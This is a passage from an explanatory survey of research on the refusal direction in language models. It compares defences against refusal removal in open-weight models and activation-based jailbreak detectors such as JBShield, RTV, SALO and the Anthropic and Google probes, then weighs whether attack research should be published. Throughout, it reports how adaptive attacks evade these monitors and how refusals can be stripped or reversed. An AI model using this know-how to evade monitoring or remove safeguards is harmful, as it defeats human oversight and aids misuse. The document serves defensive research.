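The worst-case score is more relevant to open weights, because an attacker needs only one attack to work. By that measure, INSEP's lead is larger and ART moves ahead of rerouting. The aliases had the second-lowest harm but the lowest average score, because they badly damaged some models. On Gemma-2-2B, only 17% of the protected model's answers addressed the question.

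Rerouting ranked second on average, but nearly all of its advantage came from two models. It raised the score from 0.376 to 0.766 on Llama-3.2-1B and from 0.251 to 0.583 on Mistral-7B. On the other six, its score stayed within about 0.05 of the undefended model's. Muhamed and colleagues also found that it helped little against standard removal on a Gemma model and a Qwen model, although it worked well on three other families. Zou and colleagues developed the method on Llama and Mistral, so its published settings may suit those models better than others. Brugere and colleagues searched for better settings on Qwen2.5-7B and found a version that scored 0.763, but one of the attacks still achieved a harm score of 0.824 against it.

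ReFAT did worse than no defence on five of the eight models, partly because of the attack that supplies the beginning of an answer. On Qwen2.5-7B, ReFAT raised that attack's harm from 0.10 to 0.53. Adding examples of recovery from such openings lowered it to 0.20, which fits Xie and colleagues' finding that reliance on one direction and shallow alignment are separate weaknesses.

But in Brugere and colleagues' tests, ReFAT also did worse than no defence against simple removal of the direction, the attack it trains on. Muhamed and colleagues found that it resisted standard removal well on most models. They used a released version for Llama and tried several settings on the other models, while Brugere and colleagues used one published setting throughout. Coalson and Hong could not reliably reproduce ReFAT at all, so its poor ranking may reflect the difficulty of reproducing it as much as a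 flaw in the idea.

The team that designed INSEP also ranked it, and the benchmark favours it in some ways. INSEP trains against supplied openings, which most of its rivals do not. With that attack excluded, it still averages 0.789, compared with 0.540 for second-placed ART. The attackers also drew their requests from much the same collections as INSEP's training data. When the team repeated one attack on Llama-3.2-1B with requests from an unrelated collection, harm remained at 0.033, compared with 0.489 for the undefended model.

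### What an attacker can still do

INSEP was less effective when the attacker could look for the direction in more places in Llama-3.2-1B. Worst-case harm rose to 0.328, still below the 0.795 measured without a defence. Training INSEP to cover those places reduced the harm to 0.133 but took more than three times as many steps. The team did not test an attacker who optimises a new direction against the finished model. This is a serious omission, because repeated re-estimation succeeded up to 65% of the time even against the decoys designed to resist it.

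Developers' ordinary training may provide some of the protection, since some newer releases that Young tested resisted direction-based removal better than their predecessors. But Young warns that defences built to disrupt the measurement of a direction may not help against removal methods that don't use one.

Fine-tuning is still the simplest way to get around these defenses, and it also worked against INSEP. Muhamed and colleagues exclude fine-tuning from the attacks they consider, as does *Bait-and-Recover*.

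Defences against direction-based removal could still reduce the number of people who remove refusals themselves, because many of them rely on the automated program. However, if one person fine-tunes the model to remove refusals and uploads the result, others can download it.

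## Can reading a model's internal states while it runs stop jailbreaks?

A company that hosts a model can monitor its activations during each request and block requests that look like attacks. This can't protect an open-weight model, because anyone with the weights can run it without that monitoring.

### From clusters to a detector

If harmful and harmless requests form separate clusters, a detector only has to work out which cluster a new request falls in. The developer records the model's activations on labelled examples and trains a probe to give harmful requests high scores and harmless ones low scores. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the simplest version, which averages a score over all $n$ tokens of the request:

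$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top}x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the activation at token $j$ in one layer, and $w$ is a direction learned from the examples. If $s$ exceeds a chosen threshold, the company can refuse the request or examine it more closely.

Probes add little computation because they read activations the model has already computed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate model with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

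The detection threshold is hard to set because lowering it catches more attacks but also stops more harmless requests, which are far more common. Suppose 100 requests in a million are attacks, and a detector catches 99% of them with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It would stop 99 attacks and about 50,000 harmless requests. Kramár and colleagues therefore gave false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as much weight as missed attacks when they set their thresholds.

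### JBShield and its replacement

The detector JBShield compares a request's activations with two directions, one for toxic content and one for a known family of jailbreaks. Its designers reported an attack success rate of 0% in some tests, and an adaptive attack they tried also failed. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, reached success rates of as much as 53.4% in their main adaptive tests on Llama-3-8B. In the test with that rate, the attack produced nothing to try for 12 of the 100 requests, and 47 of the other 88 got through. Recalibrating JBShield on different numbers of examples left success rates between 43.6% and 64.1%.

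Derya and Sunar then built a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures the cosine similarity between the activations and the refusal direction at three layers and the last five tokens, which turns each request into a list $f$ of 15 numbers. From 100 harmless and 100 plainly harmful requests, they calculated each group's average list $\mu$ and a matrix $\Sigma$ that records how the numbers vary together. The distance of a new request from a group is

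$$d = \sqrt{(f-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu)}$$

RTV measures how far a request lies from each group's average relative to that group's normal variation, which is called the Mahalanobis distance. It flags a request that is too far from both groups.

Suppose there were only one number, which averaged 0.1 for harmless requests and 0.4 for harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each group. A request at 0.38 is only 0.4 standard deviations from the harmful average, so RTV lets it pass and relies on the model to refuse it. A request at 0.25 is three standard deviations from both averages, which is suspicious. The attacks that beat JBShield mostly fell between the two groups like this. RTV can detect them without any example jailbreaks, whereas JBShield needs 30 from each family.

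RTV had an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.99 against those attacks. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate prompt, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use. RTV caught all 164 attack prompts with the threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, but only 81% of them at a 1% rate.

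Derya and Sunar also tried nine standard types of attack, with 50 prompts of each. RTV caught every prompt from five types and 96% from a sixth, but it did worse than JBShield on the other three:

| Attack | Caught by JBShield | Caught by RTV |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffix (GCG) | 98% | 88% |
| Evolved prompts (AutoDAN) | 97% | 72% |
| Prompts refined by another model (PAIR) | 77% | 58% |

An attacker who knew everything about RTV succeeded 7% of the time, using 13 times as much compute as it took to beat JBShield. Because so few attempts worked, the compute needed per success rose by much more than 13 times. The attacker has the conflicting aims of suppressing refusal and making the request look harmless along the same direction.

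But attackers can choose the easiest method, and RTV missed 42% of the PAIR prompts. PAIR needs no knowledge of the detector, though some of the missed prompts may not have produced a harmful answer. The adaptive tests covered only suffix attacks on one model. Derya and Sunar also note that other researchers have manipulated a model's input embeddings to evade detectors that apply the same distance measure to raw activations. Derya and Sunar designed both RTV and the adaptive attacks on it, so RTV has not yet had the kind of outside test that JBShield failed.

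### Looking earlier in the request

RTV reads only the end of the prompt. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that the signal is often stronger earlier. They paired harmful requests with harmless ones that differed in a key word. They copied activations from the harmful request into the model's processing of the harmless one, a small region at a time, and recorded where this made the model refuse.

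Across 40 pairs, copying had the strongest effect in the middle layers at the tokens just after the harmful word. In a larger test on Llama-3.2-3B, copying at the token right after the harmful word caused refusals more than 60% of the time at the best layers, compared with about 30% at the last token. Hu and colleagues call the whole pattern a refusal trajectory.

Each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. A suffix that suppresses refusal at the end of a prompt therefore can't change the activations on the request before it. This reasoning does not cover attacks that reword the request or put text in front of it.

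The team built a detector called SALO that scans about ten middle layers at every token and keeps the strongest match for each pattern it has learned. They trained it on about 5,500 labelled prompts, after removing known jailbreaks, and set the threshold so that it wrongly flagged 10% of harmless requests that sound dangerous. The table shows the share of attacks on Llama-3.1-8B that each of several detectors caught.

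| Detector | Plain harmful request | Harmful opening | Adversarial suffix | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal direction at the last token | 13.3% | 16.9% | 0.4% | 18.0% |
| Linear probe | 93.4% | 87.3% | 64.2% | 98.8% |
| Filter for improbable text | 0% | 43.7% | 100% | 67.2% |
| SALO | 98.3% | 98.8% | 85.4% | 100% |

On a Qwen model and a Mistral model, SALO caught between 88% and 99% of each type of attack. Monitoring the refusal direction caught almost none of the suffix attacks, as we would expect if suffixes suppress that direction at the last token. However, a filter that flags improbable text without using the activations caught every suffix attack.

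The team used the explanation to decide where to look, but some of its details may not matter much. When they restricted SALO to one layer and token at a time, it caught 80% of the suffixes instead of 85% and did slightly better on plain requests. But when they averaged the matches instead of keeping the strongest, detection of AutoDAN fell from 100% to zero.

SALO's adaptive test used 70 prompts on one model. Detection fell from 98.6% to 84.3%, but only one prompt both evaded SALO and obtained a harmful answer. The test was fairly gentle because the search ran for 50 steps, compared with up to 600 in the tests of RTV, and put so much weight on evasion that many prompts lost their harmful meaning. SALO may also miss requests in a code that the model cannot read, because they may never trigger the refusal process. RTV caught every request written in one such code, Base64, presumably because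 it looks for unusual activations, whether or not the model recognises harm.

### Correcting activations instead of blocking requests

A company can also correct suspicious activations and let the model answer. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. These models are often less likely to refuse a request when it comes with an image, even a blank one.

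The team studied harmful requests accompanied by images. Those the models answered formed a cluster separate from both the refused requests and the harmless ones. Many of the harmful answers contained warnings about safety or the law, so the models had apparently recognised the harm but failed to refuse. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmfulness and refusal have separate signals.

The correction, JRS-Rem, uses a direction $d$ of length one that points from the average refused request to the average answered one. It computes the activation $h$ with and without the image, calls the difference $\Delta$, and measures how much of that difference lies along $d$:

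$$s = \Delta^{\top} d, \qquad h' = h - s\,d \quad \text{if } \frac{s}{\lVert \Delta \rVert} > 0.2$$

Suppose an image moves the activation by $(3,4)$ and $d$ is $(1,0)$. Then $s$ is 3 and the ratio is $3/5 = 0.6$, so JRS-Rem removes $(3,0)$ from the movement. It keeps $(0,4)$, which may carry information about what the image shows. The ratio was usually above 0.3 for jailbreaks and below 0.1 for harmless inputs, so the correction rarely affects ordinary use.

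On one set of harmful requests with matching images, JRS-Rem cut the attack success rate from 84.9% to 12.4% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 71.7% to 2.1% on ShareGPT4V-7B. LLaVA's scores did not change on two tests of usefulness and fell from 32.1 to 31.6 on a third. An older method, which uses the direction between harmless and harmful requests, left LLaVA's attack success rate at 72.9%. The choice of direction made a large difference, which is good evidence that the explanation helped. JRS-Rem was less effective on LLaVA when the harmful content appeared only in the image, and attacks still succeeded 35.3% of the time.

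Wei and colleagues also shifted LLaVA's activations in the opposite direction, and it then answered 68% to 80% of the harmful requests it had refused. This supports their causal claim, but anyone with the weights could make the same change. They report that JRS-Rem also withstood their own adaptive attack. JRS-Rem does nothing against text-only jailbreaks, and they tested no model larger than 19 billion parameters.

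Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, are less confident that one direction can cover every attack. They plotted the activations of seven families of jailbreak on Llama-3.1-8B and found that the families occupied different regions, some of which overlapped with harmless requests. The plots reduce thousands of dimensions to three, so groups that appear to overlap may be separate in the full space.

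Their defence measures how widely the model spreads its attention over earlier tokens as it writes, compared with when it read the prompt. If the spread stays unusually wide, the defence weakens or reverses what one layer adds to the residual stream, but it has no preset direction. On two of the three main models, it stopped an average of 97% and 98.4% of attacks respectively, so a defence can do well on static tests without using an explanation of refusal.

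### What Anthropic and Google use

Anthropic's classifiers are meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first system used separate models to check requests and answers. According to Anthropic, that system increased computation by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%.

The newer system, which Cunningham and colleagues built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5, starts with a linear probe that reads the model's activations throughout every exchange. It passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier based on a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and combines the two scores:

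$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Anthropic ran the system on real traffic in December 2025 as a shadow deployment, a trial that normally records decisions without enforcing them. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second check, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Blocking every exchange the probe sent on would have meant about 110 times as many refusals. Because of the second check, the probe can flag too many exchanges with little effect on users.

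The table compares this system with its predecessors. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts by red-teamers | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on request and answer | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
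| One classifier that reads both | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is very large. The gain in robustness over the single classifier is much less certain, because it is based on finding one vulnerability in the system with the probe and two in the single classifier. The system with the probe also refused slightly more traffic than the two earlier systems.

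Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours attacking the newest system, and none found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that got it to answer all eight questions in that much detail. This test was far harder than those most academic defences have faced, although Anthropic organised it. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers, using automated tools and considerable effort.

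Google DeepMind's probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini, but they give error rates only for their research tests, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table compares a simple averaging probe, the improved probe they chose for further study, and Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a judge.

| Type of error | Averaging probe | Improved probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
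|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms: ordinary requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms: harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed: short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed: attacks in very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed: attacks over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed: known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Missed: attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

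The averaging probe fails on long prompts because a short harmful request hardly changes an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. The improved probe scores short stretches of text and keeps the highest score, much as SALO keeps its strongest match. It costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having Gemini 2.5 Flash judge every request. Using Flash for the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain, and the probe for the rest, gave a lower overall error than using either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

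Both companies' probes learn from labelled data, and neither uses the refusal direction or depends on an account of how jailbreaks work inside a model. Cybersecurity experts labelled many of Google's examples, and another classifier supplied the labels for the probe that Anthropic analysed in most detail. By the lineage test, the probes come from the more general idea that activations encode concepts, rather than from explanations of jailbreaks.

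A behavioural explanation did influence Anthropic's design. Red-teamers found that the first system could miss a harmful answer because it checked the answer without the request. Cunningham and colleagues therefore switched to a classifier that checks both together, and serious vulnerabilities per attempt fell by about half.

Anthropic also caught more attacks by combining the activation probe with the larger text classifier than by combining the two text classifiers, and used less compute. The probe helped more because its scores on past jailbreak attempts agreed less closely with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other.

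### Detection after the clusters merge

A detector of this kind works only if the model's internal states for harmful and harmless requests remain separable, while INSEP protects open-weight models by making those states overlap along the refusal direction. Nobody seems to have tested the two together, so we can only infer how much they conflict.

INSEP would probably weaken RTV most, because all 15 of RTV's numbers measure similarity to the refusal direction. A trained probe might still work, because INSEP left the two groups separable along another direction. SALO might too, because INSEP merges the groups only at the last token of the prompt and SALO also reads earlier tokens. But Brugere and colleagues cite research showing that activations can change enough to evade detectors while the model behaves as before, and they say that INSEP trains for this property.

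A company that both hosts a model and releases its weights could avoid the conflict by applying INSEP only to the released version and monitoring the original on its own servers. A business that downloads the released version and wants to monitor its own users would have to train a probe on whatever differences remained in the merged model.

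## Should explanations of attacks be published?

When Arditi and colleagues previewed the refusal direction in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, they included a notebook that let anyone try the method. They saw no new risk in releasing it. People who find flaws in software, locks or vaccines face similar decisions, and their fields have adopted quite different practices.

### Who gains from publication

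Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out the factors that determine whether publishing research helps misuse more than protection. They wrote after OpenAI had held back its GPT-2 language model in 2019 for fear of misuse. OpenAI and its critics both argued in terms borrowed from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker first and the public later. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that the same practices would suit AI. They considered only security, leaving out the other benefits of open science, so finding that a paper would help misuse more than protection isn't enough to show that it should stay private.

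How much an explanation helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. It helps most those in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Suppose that of 1,000 people who want to remove a model's refusals, 10 could work out a method alone, 200 could follow a paper, and 900 could run a finished program. Publishing the paper would help 190 people, and releasing the program would help another 700.

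Shevlane and Dafoe expected that a paper published without practical tools would often prompt further work that made its findings easier to apply. This happened with the refusal direction, although the free program that automates the edit took about a year and a half to appear. Researchers who hold back their tools can therefore delay the easy version of an attack, but they can't count on preventing it.

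Arditi and colleagues defended publishing mainly on the grounds that fine-tuning could already remove refusals. Shevlane and Dafoe would not accept this as a reason to publish. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, even if another group may soon publish the same thing or earlier papers already contain most of it. This rule makes sense when two groups are racing to publish, since each could use the other as an excuse. It is less convincing here because fine-tuning is a standard technique with many legitimate uses, and no rule about publication could have kept it from attackers.

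Knowledge meant for one side can also help the other. Shevlane and Dafoe describe Grover, a model built to generate fake news so that researchers could learn to detect it. The articles a detector missed were harder to detect, so anyone with a copy of the detector could use it to select articles that would get through. Similarly, Nasr and colleagues' attack beat a defence that used a hidden check more often when it could draw on the defence's published design. Publication also helped the designers of the decoy defence, who knew what an attacker would measure and could falsify it.

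### Patches, locks and downloaded models

Defenders gain from publication only if a fix is possible and can reach the people who need it. Software generally meets both conditions. Shevlane and Dafoe note that programmers can often write a patch within weeks, that the patch removes the flaw completely, and that many computers install it automatically.

Flaws in locks are hard to fix once they are published. In 2003, a computer security researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete fix was to replace the lock system in every affected building, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Defenders can do even less about some viruses, because nobody knows how to make a vaccine against them.

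Attacks on language models fall into two groups, depending on who holds the weights:

| Weakness | Is there a complete fix? | Who has to install it? |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | Usually | The maker or the users, often automatically |
| Master-key lock | Only a new system | Every building's owner |
| Jailbreak of a hosted model | Not so far | One company |
| Refusal removal from a downloaded model | No | Whoever holds the copy |

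A company that hosts a model can install a fix for everyone at once, as it could with a website, but it's hard to find a fix that lasts. A downloaded model is in some ways harder to fix than a lock. The owner of a building wants a better lock, but someone who downloaded a model to get harmful answers has no reason to replace it with a safer version, and the developer can't make them.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research that could be misused will make security worse in a significant share of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does. Their main reason is that AI misuse tends to exploit social habits that are hard to change. For example, criminals have faked a chief executive's voice by phone, and people can't easily stop recognising one another by voice. This reason does not apply to jailbreaks, which exploit a weakness in the model.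 The stronger reason for caution about jailbreaks is that developers can't recall open weights.

### Does understanding favour the defender?

Hobbhahn (2022), in *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability*, is more optimistic about interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Hobbhahn draws an analogy with biosecurity. Researchers who make a virus more dangerous to study defences have certainly created a danger, but may never produce a working vaccine. A vaccine against a whole family of viruses protects people without anyone creating a dangerous virus. Hobbhahn argues that most interpretability research is more like this broad vaccine.

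The first of six reasons is that a tool for understanding networks helps with safety immediately, because a developer who finds something dangerous can switch the model off. Using the same knowledge to build a more capable model takes further work. The tools also work on small models, so nobody has to build a more powerful one to use them. Developers can apply them during training, before release, and what they learn from one kind of network often carries over to others. If the tools become fast and automatic, developers could respond quickly to new dangers. Finally, Hobbhahn thinks making AI safe will probably require understanding it, whereas people can make it more capable by trial and error.

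All six reasons concern the balance between safety and capabilities, not whether jailbreakers or defenders gain more, and the first favors attackers when applied to refusal. Arditi and colleagues' ablation experiment was already a working attack, while defenders had to devise and test new training methods before they had anything to use. The experiment was also the team's best evidence, so they couldn't have published that evidence without publishing the attack. In this respect, the research resembles work on dangerous viruses more than work on vaccines, though it added little danger because fine-tuning had already produced models without refusals.

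The argument from necessity doesn't transfer well either, because attackers and defenders can both succeed without an explanation. Nasr and colleagues didn't need an account of the models' internals to break most of the defences they tried. Latent adversarial training isn't built on the refusal direction, yet it resists jailbreaks about as well as several defences that are.

Hobbhahn concedes that understanding one specific phenomenon very well may give defenders almost no advantage, and expects general methods to help more. The refusal direction is one such phenomenon, while the probes that Anthropic and Google built for their hosted models come from the more general idea that activations encode concepts. Two companies are a small sample, but their experience fits Hobbhahn's view better than the view that explanations generally help defenders more than attackers.

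Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) later addressed publication directly in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* and concluded that there was no general answer. They recommended showing risky work to a small trusted group first and publishing low-risk work widely. They urged caution because a publication is almost impossible to take back, and because a few findings have most of the effect, so several harmless papers are poor evidence that an important one will be harmless too. They thought that detection methods, such as probes, usually carried less risk than fundamental insights. They also saw drawbacks to secrecy, since outsiders can't build on work they haven't seen or find the mistakes in it, and researchers take more care over results they expect others to check.

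The people Hobbhahn and Chan consulted disagreed. Nate Soares wanted a large interpretability community that would share its findings freely, but only among its members. Neel Nanda, who later supervised the work on the refusal direction, opposed secrecy and thought that research harmful enough to hide was mostly not worth doing. Hobbhahn and Chan also quote Stephen Casper making much the same point. Avoiding such research is good advice when researchers can foresee the harm. But Arditi and colleagues were looking for a refusal circuit when they found a way to remove refusals that takes little compute, so they would have faced the decision about publishing however carefully they had chosen the project.

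### What happened in image recognition

Researchers have studied attacks on image recognition models for longer than attacks on language models. An adversarial example is an image changed too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a model misclassify it. Researchers first suspected that these errors arose because neural networks are extremely nonlinear. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued instead that networks behave too much like linear models.

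A linear model multiplies each number in the input $x$ by a weight and adds up the results. If $w$ is the list of weights and $\eta$ is the change to the image, the output changes by

$$w^{\top}(x + \eta) - w^{\top}x = w^{\top}\eta \leq \epsilon\, m\, n$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest change to any one number, $m$ is the average size of a weight, and $n$ is how many numbers the image contains. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.01 and $m$ is 0.1. With 1,000 numbers, the output can change by at most 1, but with 100,000 it can change by 100, although no part of the image has changed any more than before. Many tiny changes can add up to a large one.

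Goodfellow and colleagues used this explanation to design an attack that replaced a slow search with one quick calculation. It raised one type of network's error rate on images of handwritten digits to 89.4%. The attack was fast enough to generate new adversarial examples throughout training, so they also trained the network to classify these correctly. Its error rate then fell to 17.9% on adversarial examples and from 0.94% to 0.84% on ordinary images.

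They also trained networks on images with random changes of the same size. Those networks still misclassified 86% to 90% of the adversarial examples, so it mattered that the training used the changes the explanation had identified. The paper had used one idea to develop both a faster attack and a practical defense.

The explanation itself has held up less well. In 2016, *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* described it as generally accepted. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later measured how networks respond along the line from an image to its adversarial version. The networks were less linear along that line than along random ones, which contradicts the explanation's central assumption. The attack still works, and the 2019 paper suggests that its success had kept the theory popular. Similarly, in work on refusal, an edit that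 reliably removes refusals shows that the direction matters, but not that the account of it is right in other respects.

The defence didn't last in its original form either. Nasr and colleagues cite it as an example of training against weak attacks, which fails once attackers adapt. Many other defences also failed. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on making gradients useless to an attacker. This hinders the usual search for adversarial examples but doesn't remove them. The team described how to recognise the problem and developed a way round each of the three forms they found.

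According to Nasr and colleagues, the only adversarial training that gave image models meaningful robustness searches for the most damaging changes at every stage of training. It protects only against the kinds of attack included in the search. Researchers therefore kept the idea of training on fresh attacks but replaced the shortcut that came from the explanation with a stronger search. ReFAT takes a similar shortcut by removing a known direction instead of searching for the worst disturbance. The history of image recognition gives some reason to doubt that this will be enough.

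Publishing attacks probably helped defenders of image models more than it can help defenders of language models. Nasr and colleagues point out that simple programs that need little computation break the defences of image models more reliably than people can. Anyone with a new defence could therefore test it rigorously by running a published attack. Automated attacks on language models are slower and less reliable, and skilled people often do better. A defender whose model withstands a published attack therefore learns less from the result, while an attacker still needs only one method that works.

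### The reasons researchers give

*Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the preview of the refusal direction research, gives a second reason to think the risk was small. The developer of every chat model in the study had also released the base model, which was never trained to refuse. This reason is weaker than the comparison with fine-tuning, because fine-tuning also leaves the attacker with a capable chat model. A chat model without its refusals still follows instructions, so it is more useful than a base model for most purposes, including harmful ones.

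The team hoped to inform decisions about whether to release the weights of more powerful models, and to encourage more robust safety training. The second hope was at least partly fulfilled, since several groups went on to build defences from the refusal direction, though none is yet a durable fix. The effect on release decisions is harder to check but matters more, because a developer who learns before release that the safeguards are easy to remove can still keep the weights private. However, the danger was already partly known. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that warning defenders has little value if they already know about a danger, and the earlier results on fine-tuning should have alarmed anyone following the research.

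Nasr and colleagues accept that people could misuse their automated attack, but they make the bolder argument that keeping it private would be more dangerous, because developers would go on relying on defences that only appear to work. This argument applies even when no fix is available, because a company that learns that its filter fails can still watch accounts more closely, restrict access or postpone a release.

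The argument supports publishing success rates more clearly than it supports publishing methods, because a company could stop relying on a defence after hearing only that it had failed. Without the methods, though, other researchers would have to take that result on trust and couldn't test the next defence in the same way. Nasr and colleagues published both for this reason. They also told the companies whose models they used in their red-teaming contest what the contest was for, a courtesy that falls short of giving a company time to repair a flaw before the public hears of it.

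Giving a company time to fix a problem before publication works well for a specific jailbreak of a single hosted model, because that company can act on a private report. An explanation is harder to handle this way. Arditi and colleagues found the same weakness in models from several developers, and a private warning would not have changed the copies people had already downloaded. Sharing the explanation only with a small trusted group might also have left out the researchers who later used it to build defences, since nobody could have known in advance who they would be.

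As a compromise, Shevlane and Dafoe suggest deciding separately whether to publish the insight, the detailed results, the code, the trained models and the easy-to-use tools, since these help different people. A skilled attacker can rebuild the code from a good paper, so publishing the code helps less skilled attackers most.

### When withholding buys time

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first. They are not publishing their methods or saying exactly when they made the discoveries. They have also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

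Withholding the explanation makes sense here because a replacement for the vulnerable methods already exists. The post-quantum standards, newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers, rely on different mathematics, so the weaknesses don't affect them. Organisations need time to switch, but they don't need to know how the attacks work to do so. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own switch to take several years and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems done sooner.

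A simple model shows when this approach helps. Let $D$ be the number of months before attackers discover a weakness for themselves. Let $M_p$ be the number of months defenders need to fix it if the details are public, and $M_w$ the number they need if the details are withheld. Attackers can exploit the weakness for

$$E_{\text{publish}} = M_p \qquad E_{\text{withhold}} = \max(0,\; M_w - D)$$

months. Suppose attackers would need eight months to discover it:

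| Situation | $M_p$ | $M_w$ | Exposure if published | Exposure if withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A replacement is ready | 12 | 12 | 12 months | 4 months |
| Nobody has invented a fix | 12 | 24 | 12 months | 16 months |
| Copies that nobody can fix | never | never | Permanent, from now | Permanent, from month 8 |

Secrecy helps when it delays attackers by more than it delays defenders. In the first case, it doesn't slow defenders down, so it protects people for the whole eight months. In the second, fewer people can work on the fix, and the delay does more harm than the secrecy prevents. In the third, secrecy only postpones the harm. The numbers are invented, and real attackers don't all learn of a weakness in the same month, but the comparison doesn't depend on the exact figures.

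The cryptography case is closest to the first row, with two complications. Two companies found weaknesses independently, which suggests that others could find them soon, and Anthropic and OpenAI point out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. This is a reason to announce that the weaknesses exist, so that people hurry, but rivals also learn from the announcement that there is something to look for. Partial disclosure also causes confusion, because outsiders can't judge the danger for themselves. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets by the time the companies made their statement.

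The refusal direction belongs in the other two rows. No replacement was available in April 2024, so developers of future models needed somebody to invent a defence, and people have since built defences that depended on knowing the explanation. For models that were already public, withholding the explanation could only have delayed the attack, and attackers could cheaply fine-tune those models instead. Arditi and colleagues were therefore probably right to publish the explanation.

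Publishing the notebook is harder to justify. Anyone able to train a new defence could have reproduced the method from the paper, so a ready-made version mainly helped people with less skill. Withholding it would have hindered defenders little, though it would not have delayed attackers for long, because the method is so simple.

Nasr and colleagues urge researchers to release defences in a form that other people can easily attack, since a defence's designers are seldom the only ones who need to know whether it works. ReFAT, for example, was harder for other teams to test because it had no official code.
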